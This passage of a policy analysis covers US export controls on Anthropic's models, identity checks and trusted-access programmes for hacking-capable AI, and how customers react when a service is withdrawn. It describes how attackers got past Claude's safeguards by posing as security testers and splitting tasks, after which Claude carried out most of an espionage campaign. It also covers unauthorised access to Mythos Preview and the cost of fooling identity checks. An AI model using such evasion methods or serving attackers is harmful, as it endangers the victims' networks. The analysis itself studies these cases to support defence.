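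BIS's 2016 explanation raises another problem for the distillation argument. In it, BIS considered a hacker who uses a password to take technology from a company's database, and concluded that the hacker, not the unwitting company, causes the release. A distiller who opens thousands of accounts under false names looks a lot like that hacker. On this reasoning, the Chinese laboratory would need the licence rather than Anthropic.

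Rozenshtein offers the government a narrower theory. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and a model's answer can contain such information. If Fable 5 gave a foreigner working instructions for building a controlled weapon component, that written exchange would plainly reveal technology, so it could be a release. This seems the soundest of the theories, but it supports controls on certain answers, and the letter did not mention any. A ban on all access would also cover answers the model has not yet given, which looks like the potential access that BIS has said is not a release.

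The eventual settlement fits this narrower theory better than the order did. Anthropic can keep dangerous information from foreigners without knowing anyone's nationality by blocking it for everyone, and the new classifier does roughly that.

Anthropic had one more possible defence, an exemption for published software and technology. It looks weak, because it covers material that people can pass on without restriction, and Anthropic never gave anyone a copy of the model. The Treasury's sanctions powers might have reached further than Commerce's, since they already cover some cloud services provided to Russia. But Congress has barred the use of those powers against "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

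### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, DC. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that the model's outputs were protected informational materials. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

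Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had never been only about Legion. She said it was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to her firm's page, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

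The case therefore left the legal question open, and Commerce can make the same claim again. Anthropic was the company best placed to test that claim, but it had strong reasons to settle quickly because two of its newest products were off the market and it was preparing to go public.

### Rules for the next model

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had prompted it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said such work belonged to CAISI.

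Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy Departments had not formally reviewed the order. They normally review export licence applications, but he said that "is informed" letters do not require such a review. Skipping it makes the letters fast, as intended, but also lets one department withdraw a product used around the world without persuading any other. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making policy in private letters to single companies.

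Kessler told the committee that the order was a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). In the meantime, he pointed to a voluntary scheme in an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The scheme asks developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release and to agree on "trusted partners" who get early access. When a congressman asked what would make the next laboratory cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models' spread. A developer that declines to take part therefore has to consider the possibility of receiving a similar letter.

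Mayer Brown suggested a more predictable method, in which BIS could define the technical features that worry it and put models with those features in a temporary category on the control list. Every developer would then know which models were controlled. Nobody had announced such criteria by August, when senators wrote to ask what public process and standards the administration uses to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

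Congress was considering its own measures. In late July Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a framework for testing frontier models before release. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the June letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

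### All customers or none

Anthropic could already cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it ran the models itself. Within hours of receiving a government letter, it stopped access worldwide to two of the most capable models available. This is the clearest demonstration so far of the advantage that Shevlane claimed for hosting in 2022, that a developer can correct a mistake after release. That advantage does not extend to models released for download, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in the same month. No government letter could have stopped people from using the downloaded copies. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit organisation, told Thomas and colleagues that nobody knew how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

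However, Anthropic could not block only the people the order covered. A provider can guess a customer's location from their internet connection and payment card, but the order depended on citizenship. It covered a French engineer living in Texas but not an American living in Paris. Many people also use a model through another company's product or a cloud platform run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so Anthropic may know only the intermediary.

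Israel had found it much easier to cut off Saudi Arabia's access to Pegasus spyware in 2020. NSO had a few dozen government customers, each with its own system, so letting one licence lapse affected one customer. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. With that many customers and no record of their nationality, it could obey an order against foreigners only by refusing everyone, including the security teams using Mythos 5 to defend American networks.

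The exemption of 26 June avoided the problem by basing access on institution rather than nationality. A foreign engineer at a listed institution could use Mythos 5 again, but an American engineer at an unlisted company still could not.

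## Identity checks and trusted-access programmes

Anthropic shut out every customer in June because it did not know which were foreigners. Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, and several proposals would put a similar duty on companies that rent out chips or models. OpenAI and Anthropic have set up programmes that give only approved users access to their riskiest models.

### What banks must do

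American banks follow "know your customer" (KYC) rules. Egan and Heim (2023) set out the main duties in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. A bank must verify a new customer's identity and, if the customer is a company, identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it or own a large share of it. The bank must also look more closely at customers it considers risky, monitor accounts after opening them, and report suspicious activity to the US Treasury.

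Bank reporting rules did little until regulators enforced them. Few banks filed the required reports between 1972 and 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase. Some customers avoided the requirement to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day by splitting their deposits into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that is now a crime. American financial firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022.

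A model provider could check identity in much the same way, by asking for a passport or a company registration. Finding the beneficial owner would be harder but more useful, since a customer registered in Singapore may belong to a Chinese laboratory. A provider would learn far more from monitoring than a bank does, because it can read the customer's questions. A bank can see that a customer paid a chemical supplier, but not what the customer wanted to make. Banks must report what they find, whereas AI companies have mostly decided for themselves what to tell the government.

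### Checking who rents the chips

Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to do the checks, and only on very large customers. Their threshold was a total number of computing operations, initially set near the amount used to train GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out each customer's total without looking at its code or data. They would get a warning when a customer reached 50 or 80 per cent of the threshold, and would cut off any customer that crossed it without passing the checks.

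A customer above the threshold would name its directors and beneficial owners, give the owners' nationalities and home addresses, and describe what the computing was for. The cloud company would tell the government about high-risk cases, such as a customer with unclear funding or one that asked for far more computing than leading models need.

Egan and Heim expected some customers to evade the scheme by splitting a project among several accounts or hiding behind shell companies. They suggested that cloud companies compare customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names that appear on both lists. They also hoped that a new federal register of beneficial owners would expose shell companies, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

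A scheme like this could detect a laboratory training a large model from scratch, but it would miss most distillation. The copied answers are a tiny fraction of the text in a full training run, so a developer can train on them with computing power far below the threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a much broader rule in January 2024. American companies that rent out servers and storage would have to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, not only the largest, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also have to report any deal that could let a foreigner train a large model that might be used for malicious hacking. The rule would let the Commerce Department restrict accounts for particular foreigners or whole countries.

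The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to others, often through resellers that may not record the hackers' identities. Companies answering an earlier notice said they usually asked new customers only for an email address and a payment method. Some commenters doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers, and others feared that foreign customers would move to non-American clouds. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that the proposed definition of covered services was broad enough to include proxy services and domain name resolution, and that violations could bring criminal penalties.

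BIS took comments on its proposed rule until 29 April 2024 but did not finalise it. President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reporting duty in January 2025, but the identity checks rest on an older order, which he signed on the last full day of his first term in 2021. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025. VOVE ID, a company with an interest in identity checks, still described the final version as pending in 2026 in its *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*. BIS has instead attached customer checks to its chip controls, including the November 2026 rule on data centres abroad.

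### OpenAI's trusted access

It makes more sense for a model provider to ask for proof of identity when a customer wants a risky capability than when the customer reaches a certain size, because the provider has millions of small customers and can see nearly everything they ask for. A cloud company, by contrast, has a few very large customers and cannot see what they compute.

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its advanced models through the API. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) went further for security work. It gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to fix the code or from somebody planning an attack. A filter based only on the wording has to block both or help both, whereas trusted access lets OpenAI also consider who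 is asking.

OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Approval for either reduces refusals, meaning that the model helps with some security requests it would otherwise turn down. OpenAI listed the tiers at the end of November 2026:

| | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals, companies and governments | Businesses only, apart from a few exceptions |
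| Intended work | Reviewing code and fixing flaws | Analysing malware, sorting reported flaws, checking fixes | Authorised attacks on test systems and research into new flaws |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |

Access to GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model, requires separate approval on top of Red, and OpenAI accepts API requests to it only from network addresses on its approved list.

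Individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan and pass a check of their government ID, according to OpenAI and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present. OpenAI accepts only keys whose secret can't be copied off the device, so a thief who has only a member's password can't log in. Organisations describe their security work and how they plan to use the models, and paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell access or build it into products for their customers.

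In April 2026 OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By September thousands of people across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak*.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview. It shared the model only with a small group of enterprise partners when it announced it in April 2026, according to Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*. The partners were to use it for defensive security work under Project Glasswing. In June, the Commerce Department approved a list of more than 100 American institutions for its successor, Mythos 5.

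Soon after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets access.

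The companies' methods are now more alike than that contrast suggests. Anthropic has hand-picked partners but also runs a verification programme for security professionals. OpenAI reserves its strongest hacking models for organisations it has approved. One of its criteria, how much an applicant could strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", requires judgement.

The government can also influence who gets a model. In June, OpenAI temporarily limited GPT-5.6 to chosen partners at the government's request. By the end of November, ordinary customers could use the main version, GPT-5.6 Sol, with standard safeguards, and only the more permissive GPT-5.6 Cyber required approval. The partners therefore got a head start, much like the early access for "trusted partners" in President Trump's order of 2 June.

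### What monitoring has caught

The best-documented case of a provider catching misuse predates these programmes. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group that was trying to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the break-ins succeeded.

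The group's operators chose the targets and built a program that passed tasks to Claude. Claude then searched the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In one sequence described in Anthropic's full report, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

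The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security companies that were testing defences. They also split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and ran them through many accounts behind a network that hid their location. Anthropic did not sell access in China, so the group should not have had any accounts.

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress in December 2025 how the company responded to the campaign. In the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he says Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, when an automated system triggered a human investigation. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also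 shared technical details with other AI companies.

Two weeks is quick by the standards of espionage, but slow against an attacker whose AI can search a network and break in within hours. The bans stopped the group from using those accounts but could not undo the break-ins. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its continuing access to some victims' systems to other teams, who would not have needed Claude to get in.

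The account comes from Anthropic alone, and its public report leaves out the network addresses and code samples that outside researchers would need to check it. Some of the evidence for Chinese involvement is circumstantial, such as the operators taking lunch breaks and holidays on a Chinese schedule. But the report is unflattering to Anthropic, which admits that its own product did most of the work.

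Trusted access would have made it harder for the 2025 attackers to pose as employees of a security company. They only had to tell Claude that they worked for one, whereas an applicant to Daybreak has to convince OpenAI. Trusted access would have done less to stop them from splitting up tasks, because an unverified account could probably make many of the smaller requests. Providers still depend on monitoring for those.

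Anthropic now tracks many groups that misuse its models. Malpedia's page on *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) also lists the company's September 2026 misuse report, with 37 tracked groups.

### How people got in anyway

The distillation campaigns used fraudulent accounts and resellers to get past ordinary sign-up checks on a large scale. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports a smaller breach, in which members of a private chat group guessed the web address of a restricted model, Mythos Preview, and got in on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had clues from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up, according to Fortune (2026).

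The group had reportedly used the model continuously, though not for attacks, and still had access when Bloomberg reported the breach in late April. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had found no effect on its own core systems. Its wording suggests it learned of the breach from journalists. If so, its monitoring missed outsiders using one of its most closely guarded products, perhaps because it screened for dangerous requests and theirs were harmless.

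Checking Anthropic's partners would not have prevented this intrusion, because the weak point was a supplier's system. But the intruders could only use the model, so Anthropic could shut them out once it knew about them. If they had obtained the weights, Anthropic could not have recovered them.

OpenAI's identity checks had a fault. After correcting it, the company removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to apply again. It did not explain the fault, but the need for new checks suggests that some people had gained access without proper ones.

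OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its more permissive models on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about who the users are and what they want. Daybreak is nevertheless available through Amazon's cloud platform, so Amazon may have to do some of the customer checks.

### A million sign-ups

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that the checks will not prevent all misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people apply, 1,000 of them impostors, and that the check wrongly rejects two per cent of honest applicants and wrongly accepts five per cent of impostors. It would then turn away 19,980 honest applicants and admit 50 impostors.

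The check would admit 50 impostors and stop 950. It would also reject 19,980 honest people, about 21 for every impostor it stopped. Reviewing each of those rejections for ten minutes would take 3,330 hours, roughly a year's work for two people. A large AI company could afford that. But OpenAI says its support staff can neither overturn a failed verification nor explain it. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes passing the identity check and being refused anyway, though Anthropic's programme had accepted them at once. One complaint doesn't show how often such refusals happen.

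Impostors can also try again. If each attempt has a five per cent chance of success, an impostor needs 20 on average to get one account. At $5 per false identity, that account costs $100, which an intelligence service could easily afford. A laboratory that wanted 24,000 accounts, about as many as Anthropic counted in its February accusation, would need 480,000 attempts, costing $2.4 million. The answers those accounts collected would have cost only about $770,000 at list price. Identity checks should therefore do more against distillation, which needs thousands of accounts, than against spies, who need only a few.

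The laboratory could get around this by paying real people to pass the check and hand over their accounts. Banks have the same problem with "money mules", who lend their accounts to criminals. Requiring a hardware key makes selling an account more awkward, since the seller has to hand over the device as well as the password.

### Privacy, exclusion and market power

Identity checks create stores of personal documents that thieves want. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users through a contractor. A provider can reduce this risk by deleting the documents after the check and keeping only the result.

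Monitoring is harder to reconcile with privacy, because the provider has to read what customers ask. Some customers arrange for OpenAI not to store their requests, and in April OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might not be available to them. It now lets these customers use GPT-6 Cyber if they set up a separate safety process. Egan and Heim's cloud scheme avoids most of this problem because it needs only billing records and ownership details, but it gives the government much less warning of what a customer is doing.

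Some people cannot get access whatever evidence they offer. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and individuals generally cannot apply for Red, which excludes independent researchers who look for flaws in their spare time. Even rich allies depend on companies' decisions for access. Quartz (2026) noted that OpenAI had offered the European Union access to GPT-5.5-Cyber before Anthropic offered comparable access to its own model.

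To address the complaint about small users, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help for organisations that protect essential services. Under its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), security companies can also use the restricted models in their work for clients. That probably suits a small water utility better than having its own account, since the utility may have no staff who could use one. It does not help a researcher in a country where OpenAI does not offer the programme.

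The checks also give providers power over the security industry. OpenAI decides which security companies get its best hacking models, and it also sells security products, so some applicants are its competitors. The early users that Quartz lists are mostly large companies, such as Cisco, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike. Banks also turn customers away, but they do so under state rules and inspection. Shevlane, responding to the same worry about hosting, suggested that governments could set the rules for access. That would curb favouritism by the companies, but it would also let officials decide who gets access, as Lutnick did with Mythos 5 in June.

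Finally, a customer who fails the check can download an open-weight model. In February, OpenAI predicted that many models with strong hacking skills, some of them open-weight, would soon be widely available, and concluded that defenders should get the strongest tools first. The British government estimates that open-weight models catch up in six or seven months, so a refusal can hold back an attacker, or a wrongly rejected defender, for about that long.

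In the example of a million sign-ups, the check delays 950 impostors and 19,980 honest applicants. It is worth having only if delaying one impostor prevents at least 21 times as much harm as delaying one honest applicant causes. That seems likely for the strongest hacking models, because one criminal gang can attack hundreds of networks in six months. It is much less likely for a model whose skills an open-weight model already matches, because a refused impostor would lose almost nothing.

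## What customers do when a service is withdrawn

Customers who lose a service have a strong reason to replace it, because they have built products or power stations that depend on it. In 1974 the United States stopped signing new contracts to enrich uranium, and since 2024 American companies and officials have cut off several groups of AI customers. Some of these customers turned to rival suppliers or tried to build replacements themselves, but it is hard to tell how many would have done so anyway.

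### Enrichment as a service

A foreign power company sent natural uranium to American government plants, which raised its share of uranium-235, the isotope most reactors burn, from 0.7 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent. The United States kept the technology secret because the same process can raise the share to the 90 per cent or more used in nuclear weapons.

In the early 1970s only the United States sold uranium enrichment on a large scale, which gave it influence over other countries' nuclear programmes. A buyer's government had to sign an agreement limiting how it used the fuel. The State Department's 1974 *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* noted that depending on the United States for refuelling helped hold buyers to these agreements.

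At first the service also deterred countries from building their own enrichment plants. In 1956 six Western European countries made a joint plant one of their main aims, but an American offer of cheap, plentiful fuel discouraged them, according to SIPRI's *A history of non-proliferation efforts*. France went ahead alone because it wanted highly enriched uranium for a hydrogen bomb, and its plant at Pierrelatte started up between 1964 and 1967 despite strong American opposition. SIPRI concludes that American policy delayed the spread of enrichment plants but could not stop it.

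### The 1974 halt

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American plants, tightened its terms in 1973. Customers had to sign eight years before their first delivery and commit to at least ten years of purchases. During the changeover, customers who needed a first delivery between mid-1978 and mid-1982 had to sign by 30 June 1974, according to GAO, Congress's auditor.

In March 1974 the Commission's Brussels office reported that Europeans had little interest. Two European groups, Urenco and Eurodif, were planning their own enrichment plants, and power companies wanted to stay free to buy from them. But the oil crisis led governments to plan more reactors, and Urenco's timetable slipped by two years. By the deadline Western Europe had sent in 33 requests.

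The Commission had signed contracts to fuel reactors totalling 273,000 megawatts and had requests for another 91,000, but its plants could fuel at most 320,000. It stopped signing new contracts on 9 June, except with Egypt, Israel and Iran, to which President Nixon had promised fuel.

On 6 August the Commission announced firm contracts for all 15 pending American requests and 33 of the 78 foreign ones. For the other 45, it offered conditional contracts that would take effect only if regulators approved the use of recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. Nixon promised to supply these customers regardless of what the regulators decided, but he resigned three days later. The Commission also stopped offering new long-term contracts and left private companies to build the next plants. By early 1975 no company had firmly committed to building one.

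No customer with a firm contract lost fuel, but a country planning more reactors could no longer count on the United States to fuel them.

### What the halt caused

The European enrichment projects began before the halt. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco in 1970, and a French-led group formed Eurodif in 1973. SIPRI says early multinational projects like these had much more to do with independent fuel supplies and profit than with preventing the spread of weapons. The halt may have brought the European projects more customers and made governments more willing to pay for them.

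*Memorandum From David Elliott of the National Security Council Staff* warned the White House in spring 1975 that America's position as a nuclear supplier was "badly eroding". Its examples were that France was building a large plant, Britain had moved enrichment contracts to the Soviet Union, and Brazil was about to sign a multibillion-dollar deal with West Germany because it no longer saw the United States as reliable.

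The French plant is weak evidence, since France had planned it before the halt. Britain may have been attracted simply by the Soviet Union's offer of slightly lower prices and more flexible terms than the Americans'. Brazil is the best of the three examples, and it mattered most for proliferation. The deal covered eight reactors, a factory to make their fuel, an enrichment plant and a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel. Brazil would therefore have owned the technology that the United States had always refused to export.

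Even so, the halt was probably not Brazil's only reason for turning to West Germany. Brazil had ordered experimental centrifuges from West Germany in the 1950s, so its interest in enrichment predated the halt, and no American contract would have included an enrichment plant. Elliott also wanted the president to decide quickly whether to build more American capacity, and the loss of Brazil helped his case. The halt probably explains the timing of Brazil's turn to West Germany better than it explains Brazil's interest in the technology.

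The United States pressed both countries to drop the enrichment and plutonium plants, without success. The German project then ran into delays, and Brazil's navy secretly developed its own centrifuges. In 1987 Brazil announced that it could enrich uranium.

In 1975 Iran took over a 10 per cent share in Eurodif that Sweden had given up, which entitled it to fuel but not to the technology. After the 1979 revolution Iran never received any Eurodif fuel, and Iranian officials later publicly cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home. But Iran hid its first enrichment plant, which suggests it wanted more than reactor fuel.

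### The fuel bank

Washington soon tried to repair its reputation. In 1977 President Carter announced plans to expand American enrichment, and in 1978 Congress passed a law promising a reliable supply to countries with acceptable policies. The law also included a proposal for an international fuel authority, which governments never set up, to serve only countries that built no new enrichment or plutonium plants under national control.

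A more modest version came decades later. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved a fuel bank in 2010, and the bank, in Kazakhstan, received its uranium in 2019. It holds 90 tonnes, roughly enough for one full load of a large reactor. A country that accepts the agency's inspections can buy from the bank at market prices if political events cut off its normal supply. Buyers do not have to give up enrichment, a requirement that many developing countries had opposed.

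No country drew on the bank in its first five years. That may mean the reserve reassured countries, but by then several suppliers were competing for customers, which probably protected them better against a cut-off. An international evaluation of the nuclear fuel cycle recommended a competitive market for the same reason in 1980. The bank is also too small to matter to a country with dozens of reactors, and it did not persuade Iran to stop enriching.

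### The American companies' bans on China

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, and China blocked the app, but Chinese developers could still reach OpenAI's models through the API. The company warned them in June 2024 that this access would end, and it cut them off on 9 July. It gave no specific reason, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*.

Chinese competitors were ready with offers for OpenAI's former customers. Baidu offered them 50 million free tokens, plus as many again as they had been using at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. Alibaba offered 22 million and Zhipu 150 million, split between two models. The Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China* reported that Tencent was giving new users 100 million until the end of July. TechNode (2024) listed further offers from the start-ups 01.AI and Baichuan.

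These gifts cost little. The Chinese company iFlytek charged about three US cents for 10,000 tokens, so 50 million tokens were worth about $150. The companies had also been cutting prices before OpenAI's warning. In May, after ByteDance started a price war, Alibaba cut some prices by up to 97 per cent and Baidu made two of its smaller models free to businesses, according to Fortune (2024).

These companies already had models, so OpenAI's block did not lead them to start building them. The block did bring them customers, though nobody has published how many. Some customers may have kept using OpenAI's models. Microsoft still offered the models to customers in Hong Kong and directed those on the mainland to its Chinese partner, and developers could disguise their location.

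In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other countries it does not serve. Anthropic argued that such companies could be legally required to share data with their governments or work with intelligence services. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Zhipu quickly offered Claude users 20 million free tokens to switch.

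Many Chinese users kept their access through transfer stations and false accounts. Customers that followed the rules were probably the most likely to leave, while a laboratory copying Claude's answers had a strong reason to find another way to get access.

### Responses to the June 2026 shutdown

The June order also cut off allies. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given the Canadian government access to Mythos earlier that month. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere's models can run on a customer's own machines, so the order also gave customers a reason to buy from the company.

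Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). A German member of the European Parliament proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. In India, Anthropic's second-largest market, some people called for a national AI fund and others for wider use of open-source and Chinese models, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026).

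The public money, however, mostly came before the order of 12 June:

| Programme | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: computing power | 2024 | C$2 billion |
| South Korea: national AI models | August 2025 | 530 billion won (about $390 million) |
| Britain: Sovereign AI fund | April 2026 | £500 million |
| European Union: technology sovereignty package | 3 June 2026 | €422 billion target over ten years, from sources not yet settled |
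| Canada: "AI for All" strategy | 4 June 2026 | C$1 billion |
| India: annual AI fund | Proposed after the order | ₹500 billion a year (about $5 billion) |

The European figure is a hoped-for total of investment in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, so it is a poor guide to how much Europe will spend on models. Under the proposed rules, only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble".

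Canada's C$1 billion is firmer but smaller, and covers business adoption and support for Canadian AI companies, according to The Executive Brief's *Canada puts CA$1 billion behind sovereign AI to loosen America's grip*. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026) reports that the British fund had invested undisclosed sums in three start-ups by July.

The order therefore cannot have caused most of this spending, though a general fear of dependence did play a part. Europeans had already faced sudden American tariffs and demands for Greenland, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public bodies off Microsoft's systems. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had always known they were dependent but "never really felt" it. If she is right, the order may mainly affect budgets that governments have yet to write.

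Private investors may respond faster. Mistral, a French company and Europe's best-known model developer, was reportedly in talks in June to raise $3.5 billion. The reports came within four days of the order, so the talks had probably started before it.

### How many people use Chinese models

Customers who want a model that nobody can withdraw often end up with a Chinese one, because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. Fedasiuk wrote in August 2026 that Chinese open models handle most of the world's AI work, citing a website that put their share at 60 per cent. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* gives a lower figure for 2025.

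The ARY News figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) covers 100 trillion tokens that passed through it. Chinese open models had 1.2 per cent of the tokens in one week of late 2024 and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025, but averaged about 13 per cent over the year. The headline therefore presented the peak weeks on one service as typical use worldwide.

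Chinese models' share of usage on OpenRouter has since risen a lot. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that Chinese companies accounted for 52 per cent of the tokens going to the nine largest developers in mid-April 2026, up from 15 per cent a year before. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that Chinese open models made up more than half of all usage by summer. He dates most of the rise to the months after March, which is hard to reconcile with CodeSOTA's April figure, so the two sources probably measure different things.

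OpenRouter is a small part of the market. The 2025 study covered 100 trillion tokens. In October 2025 OpenAI said that its API was processing six billion tokens a minute. At that rate, it would process 100 trillion in under 12 days. OpenRouter's customers also tend to be developers who compare prices and switch easily. Its figures leave out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and customers in China who buy directly from Alibaba or Baidu.

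Tokens are also a poor measure of spending. If Chinese models had 52 per cent of the tokens and every other model cost ten times as much per token, Chinese models would account for about 10 per cent of spending. According to CodeSOTA, tokens from the most expensive developers cost 10 to 30 times more.

Download counts don't measure use reliably either. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads, according to Fortune (2026), but one developer may download the same model many times and another may download it and never use it. The best-supported claim is that Chinese models handled about half of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026. Their share of AI use worldwide is unknown, and their share of AI spending is probably much smaller than their share of tokens.

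### Why customers switched

Price explains most of the shift on OpenRouter. Fortune reports that Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the leading American ones, and that DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs about a twelfth as much as GPT-5.5 while scoring similarly on benchmarks. That is a large saving for a company that processes millions of documents a day.

Lost access explains little of the shift to Chinese models on OpenRouter, because most customers there could also choose American models. Chinese models had already reached about half of the tokens two months before the June order, and their summer share shows no obvious jump after it.

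Reliability may also have been a reason customers moved, but nobody seems to have asked a large group of them why. The same models are both cheaper and more reliable, so usage figures alone cannot separate the effects of price and reliability.

Access mattered most in China. Developers there who lost OpenAI's API in July 2024 could take Baidu's offer or find a way around the block, whatever the price.

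### Two readings

One view is that customers who can rely on a service will not bother to build their own. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and software, partly so that other countries would not depend on China's. Its premise is that customers will stay once they have bought in. On this view, the June order was a serious mistake. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that the order treated allies as adversaries and would lead them to treat America the same way. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school told Nolan that cutting off access might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later.

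On the other view, serious rivals will build their own models with or without access to the service, so access only helps them. They earn money with the service, learn from it and copy its answers. If the provider cuts them off, it loses some sales, but the rivals lose these benefits, which are worth more.

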